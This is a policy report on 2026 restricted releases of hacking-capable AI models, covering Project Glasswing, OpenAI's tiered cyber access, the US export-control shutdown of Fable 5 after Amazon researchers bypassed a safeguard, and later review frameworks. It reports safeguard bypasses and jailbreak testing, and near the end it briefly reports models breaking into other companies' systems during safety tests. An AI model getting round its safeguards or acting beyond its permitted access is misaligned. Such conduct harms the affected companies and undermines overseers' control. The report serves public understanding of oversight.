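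Maintainers had repaired 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Counting less serious flaws too, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 97 of 1,596 reported flaws had been repaired, or 6 per cent. Anthropic expected many more repairs, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It had also probably missed some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledged a shortage of people. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

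By late May, fixing flaws was the slowest part of the work. This supports keeping the model restricted, because attackers with the same model could have found many of the same flaws before maintainers fixed them. But it also supports giving access to more defenders, at least those who can repair their own code. Companies using Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model through a security product had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic said they could work this quickly because they were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

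### OpenAI verifies individuals

OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and automated checks where possible.

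In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps people find out what a suspicious file does. The company offered it only to the highest tiers of the programme, starting with a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers. On 7 May, OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber, for people who protect critical infrastructure.

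OpenAI illustrated the tiers with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the attack on the live website. Because a stolen account would give a criminal the same abilities, OpenAI required individuals with access to the most permissive models to use stronger login protection from 1 June.

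The programmes differed in whom they admitted and how.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Biology and related sciences |
| Who gets access | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Individuals and teams verified by OpenAI | Organisations approved by OpenAI |
| Size in spring 2026 | About 50 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | Not published |
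| Published criteria | Maintains critical software | Identity and evidence of defensive work, with stricter checks for higher tiers | Legitimate research with public benefit, controls against abuse, secure systems |

OpenAI's approach in biology was closer to Anthropic's. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. The Decoder reported that the company at first offered it only to qualifying business customers in the United States. These customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users on secure systems. An independent biologist who proved her identity could still fail to qualify. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* announced that eligible organisations worldwide could apply.

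Verifying individuals gives more defenders access but creates more chances for something to go wrong. As an invented example, suppose each user has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. If users are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year among *n* users is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for 50 users and over 99 per cent for 5,000. Fifty organisations can't be counted as 50 users, though, because each may have hundreds of employees using its access. The harm also depends on what one account can do before somebody closes it. Proof of identity doesn't show what a person intends to do, so OpenAI's approach relies heavily on monitoring.

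The two companies also disagreed about how good safeguards had become. OpenAI wrote on 14 April that its existing safeguards were sufficient for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for stronger models. In late April it released GPT-5.5 to the public. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent testing had found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. But on 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model as capable as Mythos Preview. One of these judgements was probably wrong, unless the small difference in ability mattered a great deal. Neither company published enough about failed and successful misuse for outsiders to tell which one.

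GPT-5.5's release also shortened the period in which withholding Mythos Preview could have much effect. Within about three weeks, anyone who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards had a fairly close substitute. After that, the protection from Anthropic's restriction depended largely on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

### Altman's criticism and the partners' advantage

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Core Memory* podcast that Anthropic was using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared the announcement to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in the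 industry use safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader release.

Altman's comparison is unfair about the money, since Anthropic was giving away the $100 million as credit. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic's announcement. But Altman was right that a warning about a product's power can advertise it. Partners could spend the credits only on Anthropic's own model, and those who built their security work around it would have a reason to keep paying when the credits ran out. These incentives don't make the danger less real, and the repaired flaws in OpenBSD and Linux are better evidence about it than either company's motives.

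The partners stood to gain too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and a company that finds flaws its competitors miss can win their customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hosted the model on their cloud services. Letting partners use the model only for cybersecurity limits such advantages for a bank or a chip maker, but hardly limits them for a company whose business is cybersecurity.

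Anthropic's best reply is that the companies with the most to gain are often the ones that can repair the most. Only Apple can repair the iPhone's software, and when it does, people outside Glasswing benefit too. The argument is weaker for a security company that uses the model to protect only its paying customers. A programme could ask such partners to publish their methods or share findings promptly. Some did so voluntarily, and Cisco published a specification to help other defenders build a system like its own.

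### A private company as gatekeeper

Anthropic chose which companies would get help protecting themselves, using criteria that nobody outside the company had agreed on. Neither the April nor the June announcement described how an organisation could contest a refusal. The law firm CMS writes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that companies broadly have discretion over release decisions, in contrast with the EU's more comprehensive rules. It adds that shareholders and competitors may make restraint difficult. A company under more pressure than Anthropic would have been free to release the model.

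One defence is that somebody had to choose quickly and no public body was ready. Anthropic had discussed the model with US officials, and it suggested that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually take over this work. It did not say whether that organisation would decide who gets access. Researchers had proposed a neutral board for that purpose in 2021, well before the emergency.

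OpenAI's criteria are easier for an applicant to understand, but OpenAI still wrote them and decides who meets them. Either company could have published its refusal rate, given reasons for refusals or let someone else review them without waiting for an outside body. Urgency can explain why neither did any of this in the first weeks, but it explains less as the programmes grew.

Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it announced a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and said Glasswing's members would move into one of them. Security teams could now apply instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose them, though Anthropic still judged the applications.

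### What outsiders could check

Nature's *Too dangerous to release*, a feature from May 2026, noted that researchers without access to the model could not easily tell whether all of Anthropic's fears were justified. Checking such fears is harder than usual under a restricted release, because the danger the company cites is also its main reason for denying others the access they need to test the claim. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nature that she expected more releases of this kind. If she is right, outsiders will have less to study as the models become more important.

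Some outsiders tested Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, and the security company XBOW called it a significant improvement on existing models. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Nature that it seemed to be a "big deal". These judgements make it unlikely that Anthropic made up the model's cyber abilities, but they are weaker evidence on whether restricting the model was the right response.

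Anthropic also gave the public a way to check some of its claims later. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a longer description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash. A match proves that the company had written the description by April, but not that the model found the flaw without human help or that the flaw was serious.

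Another doubt was how much risk the model would add to what attackers could already do. Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) described attackers with little technical skill already using AI to launch automated attacks on thousands of systems. In May, Anthropic accepted that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, but argued that they could not find the most sophisticated ones, or exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview. The Firefox results support this for Anthropic's own models, but GPT-5.5 was a much stronger baseline than Opus 4.6. Releasing Mythos Preview in May would probably have added less danger than releasing it on 7 April.

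### The reported leak

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to Fortune (2026), the group got in partly through one member's work for an outside contractor. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no sign that the intrusion went further.

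The reported access came through a supplier that helps Anthropic develop its models, not through a Glasswing partner, so choosing partners more carefully would not have prevented it. Anyone who restricts a model also has to control access by their own staff, contractors and suppliers, who often need it before any customer does.

The reports describe people using the model through a service, and nothing in them suggests that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could cut the group off. But if Bloomberg's account is right, unauthorised people spent about two weeks using a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. That would mean either that Anthropic's monitoring missed them or that the company responded too slowly.

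## June and July 2026: the US government steps into two releases

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest hacking models. The US government became much more involved from June. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. Before that review was in place, his administration had caused Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third model to about 20 companies.

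### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign a different version of the order on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft under which developers could have given the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before a wider release. Lawfare reported that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order, and CyberScoop reported that he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. The version he signed cut the 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

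The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a secret way of testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models. Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

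- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- choose those partners together with the government.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though some news reports described them as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners had the model for another 30, everyone else would wait 60 days. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also strong at hacking.

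A developer can decline to join the framework but cannot opt out of having its models assessed. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the NSA can label a model as covered whether or not the developer agrees, and that officials need not tell the developer the result.

The order also contains a clause denying that it authorises any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The clause only limits what agencies can do under the section it appears in, and another part of the order preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not rely on it to contest a label it thought mistaken.

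One provision directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had done little for organisations like these.

### 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 so that vetted defenders could use its full hacking ability.

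On 22 May the company still thought that nobody had safeguards strong enough for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it considered its own safeguards strong enough. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams.

The main change was a new set of classifiers covering hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past the filter would still reach only harmless material. The company also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread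 over many requests.

Outsiders had tested these safeguards before the launch. People offered rewards for finding jailbreaks spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single requests. But Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic warned that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely and said it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

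Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said US officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives a weaker account, also from a source close to the company, that officials were told about the release several times and did not object.

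### 11 and 12 June: a warning from Amazon, then a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week and got past one of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the government overreacted.

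Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to act before using export controls as a last resort. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat. Both sides agree that Anthropic did not take the models down. At 5:21 pm, almost three hours after that deadline, a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

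Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States, but not permanent residents. Breaking it could lead to criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

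The bypass may not have been the government's only reason. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. This would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which never had the safeguard that Amazon's researchers got past.

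### How serious the bypass was

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. The report did not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

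Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had repeated the exercise with other models, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

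If those tests are right, what Amazon's researchers obtained added almost no risk. But the government also had to consider what else the same method might obtain from a model with Mythos's abilities, since a bypass that turned up easy flaws might also turn up hard ones. Anthropic answered that the method reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

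Katie Moussouris, head of the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

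The government published no technical assessment. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision came from an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did think so highly of the original safeguards, the bypass alone is a weak explanation for the order. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of the bypass, but Anthropic supplied most of that evidence.

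### A licence requirement for using a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never sent one that applied to every foreigner in the world. Kessler told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

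Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before.

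Lawyers doubted that using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted remote access either.

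The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument hard to reconcile with how export rules treat ordinary software. Under those rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's executable code is not an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

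Rozenshtein, a law professor writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic and thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible. The law's definition of technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might qualify. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep such answers from foreigners. But the letter named the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

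The second ground, the rule on military intelligence, concerns certain countries, but the letter also applied to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Britain. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the restriction on foreigners was probably a by-product of the only legal tool immediately available. If so, the tool was poorly suited to the danger. With a way to check nationality, Anthropic could have kept serving an American criminal but not a British hospital.

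On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. It had built its development work around Fable 5, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised and asked the court to cancel it. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm Spencer Fane. No court has therefore ruled on the legal theory behind the letter, and the department could use it again.

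### 26 June to 1 July: access returns in steps

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by 14 June. The talks stalled two days later and then resumed. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, since the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were and could not know who would use Fable 5.

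The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It had been unavailable for about 18 days, roughly five times as long as its initial release had lasted. The foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to restore their access.

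In return, according to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers get early access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release.
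- Anthropic quickly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for government research.
- It helps develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release tests for nearly two years, so the first commitment extends an existing practice. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a continuing inconvenience for users in order to close a gap that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that the next dispute might at least start from common terms.

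### OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June to make sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

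On 26 June, the day some American organisations regained Mythos 5, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared their names with the government. Axios reported that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release, but with less strict limits. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI suggested names and officials gave feedback.

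OpenAI's own rules had not required such a narrow release. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, did not reach the Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. One reason OpenAI itself gave for releasing in phases was that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model.

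OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default", but that it was cooperating because this seemed the strongest path to a broader release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. But in June, an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration first. A company that heard both statements would have good reason to act on the stricter one.

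### The two interventions compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, after release; officials describe hours of talks | About a month of briefings before release, though OpenAI did not expect such strict limits |
| Evidence disclosed | Spoken evidence to Anthropic; no details in the letter and no published assessment | A general concern about hacking ability; no published test results from CAISI |
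| Legal force | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Length | About 18 days for Fable 5; two weeks for Mythos 5 at approved US organisations, longer for others | 13 days |
| Appeal | Apply for a licence or go to court | No formal decision to appeal against |

OpenAI got more notice and a less drastic restriction, and none of its customers lost a tool they already relied on. Neither company could check its treatment against a published standard.

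The case for the Fable 5 order depends on what officials could know on 12 June. Anthropic had spent two months warning that a model this capable was too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A credible tester had bypassed one of those safeguards, and nobody could be certain within hours how far the method would go. Anthropic had also just filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to keep its best product online. Withdrawing the model was easier to reverse than an attack. On this view, a short pause was reasonable even if the bypass later proved minor.

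That argument supports pausing public access to Fable 5, but it gives much weaker support to the order Lutnick issued. Vetted defenders already had Mythos 5's full hacking ability, so taking the model away from them did nothing to close a bypass in Fable 5. If officials distrusted a few partners, they could have asked Anthropic to remove them, and Anthropic says it had quickly removed one telecommunications company. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything, since every existing safeguard has such gaps. If weaker public models could produce the same results, the shutdown took almost no capability from attackers but deprived defenders of their best tool for two weeks or more.

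With GPT-5.6, the government acted before the public had access, when caution causes the least disruption. Government testers got time to examine a model whose hacking ability was close to Mythos Preview's, and OpenAI could fix problems while they affected only a few customers. The release also resembled the sequence in Trump's order, in which the government gets access first, then selected partners, then everyone else.

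However, 13 days gave defenders little head start. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview had taken two weeks on average to repair, so a flaw that a partner found on the first day might still have been open when GPT-5.6 reached the public. The delay was therefore useful mainly as extra testing time, though the government had already had access to the model for about a month. Meanwhile, about 20 companies could use a better product than their competitors because officials had approved them under unpublished criteria.

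Many people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's decision, so it is evidence of hostility within the government but not of the Commerce Department's motives. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the June order suggests that officials were worried about this level of hacking ability whoever built it, though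 only Anthropic faced a binding order.

Another explanation is that Anthropic's own warnings made the government more likely to target it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. If other developers draw that lesson, they may be less willing to publish alarming test results or share them with officials, and the government would then know less about the next model.

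The law did not require OpenAI to cooperate, but the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. The agencies still had until August to design the framework that would define what following that path involved.

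## July to December 2026: an unpublished US review and the powers of other governments

On 17 July 2026, two weeks before the review framework was due, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was already deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Quartz's summary of the report (2026), the companies would need US government approval before bringing partners into any launch. This requirement would affect Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar group OpenAI had formed around its own cybersecurity model. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

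The government had chosen users before. In June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return only to organisations on an approved list, and officials saw the names of the companies that would preview GPT-5.6. But CNBC's report described a permanent arrangement. It relied on unnamed people (two, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). They said a new programme called Gold Eagle would choose the users, but the government has described a different job for Gold Eagle.

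### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump's June order called for, launched on 14 July. Its members, according to the law firm Steptoe, are the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director, and the heads of the NSA and of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They are supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that several companies don't scan the same code, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports from across industry, but gave no figures for flaws received or repaired.

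This is a sensible response to the backlog of unrepaired flaws that Glasswing had exposed by May. Removing duplicates and ranking the rest would save maintainers time, though someone would still have to write each repair. A central collection of unrepaired flaws could also attract thieves. The NSA spies on foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so a company may hesitate to report a flaw that the agency could use before anyone fixes it.

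The official description doesn't mention choosing who gets a model. CNBC's sources may have mixed up the June order's clearinghouse with its provision for developers and government to select "trusted partners" jointly. Or Gold Eagle may have taken on a second, unannounced role. Companies were evidently confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership of the trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

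### The August framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House presented the final version to those three, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, but did not let them scan or photograph it. Sources told Axios they were essentially working from memory.

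The public therefore knows only what attendees, and people who heard from them, have disclosed. They told Axios that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source said the definition amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model.

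A developer can give such a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses the model. The government encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more relevant to what users will get. But by then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and a serious problem is more expensive to fix.

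"Employees" would also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule would briefly restrict internal use, which most release policies overlook. The word could also mean government employees, since the order asked for protections against insiders. Either way, the review would probably not have covered IM1, the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never prepared it for release.

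That break-in also showed that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents caused by models they have not yet released. In early August, Meta voluntarily disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a safety test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access. Anthropic had voluntarily reported a similar case the week before.

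### Open-weight models are left out

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes the exemption as applying to models made by American companies. Whether it also covers Chinese models hardly matters, because a voluntary American review could not bind Moonshot or Alibaba. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The administration has considered other tools, including making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches and putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist.

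The exemption for open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them once they are released, whereas a company could switch off a closed model within hours. It makes more sense as competition policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of competition from China. Some developers of open-weight models worry that the exemption will hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has examined. Nolan reports that these developers are unsure whether they could submit a model for review if they wanted to.

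Review can also shorten the time that closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. If the government's review and the partners' early access together delay a public release by two months, and open-weight developers keep their current pace, the lag of four to five months that AISI measured in hacking shrinks to two or three. The lag would shrink less if those developers train on the public model's answers, as American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing, because they would have to wait for the release too.

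### What the government has published since

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

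On 29 September Trump published a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, started work in October and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

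On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings. The accord covers how companies manage safety in general and does not answer the questions about the August framework.

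### Licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that the United States now has a licensing system that Congress never approved. He accepts that no single step created it. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI then limited its next release when asked, officials approved that model, and the administration wrote secret rules for future models. Conner thinks these steps together let the president set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when everyone else gets it.

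Conner is most worried about abuse. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It could hold up one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner's examples are hypothetical. He also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

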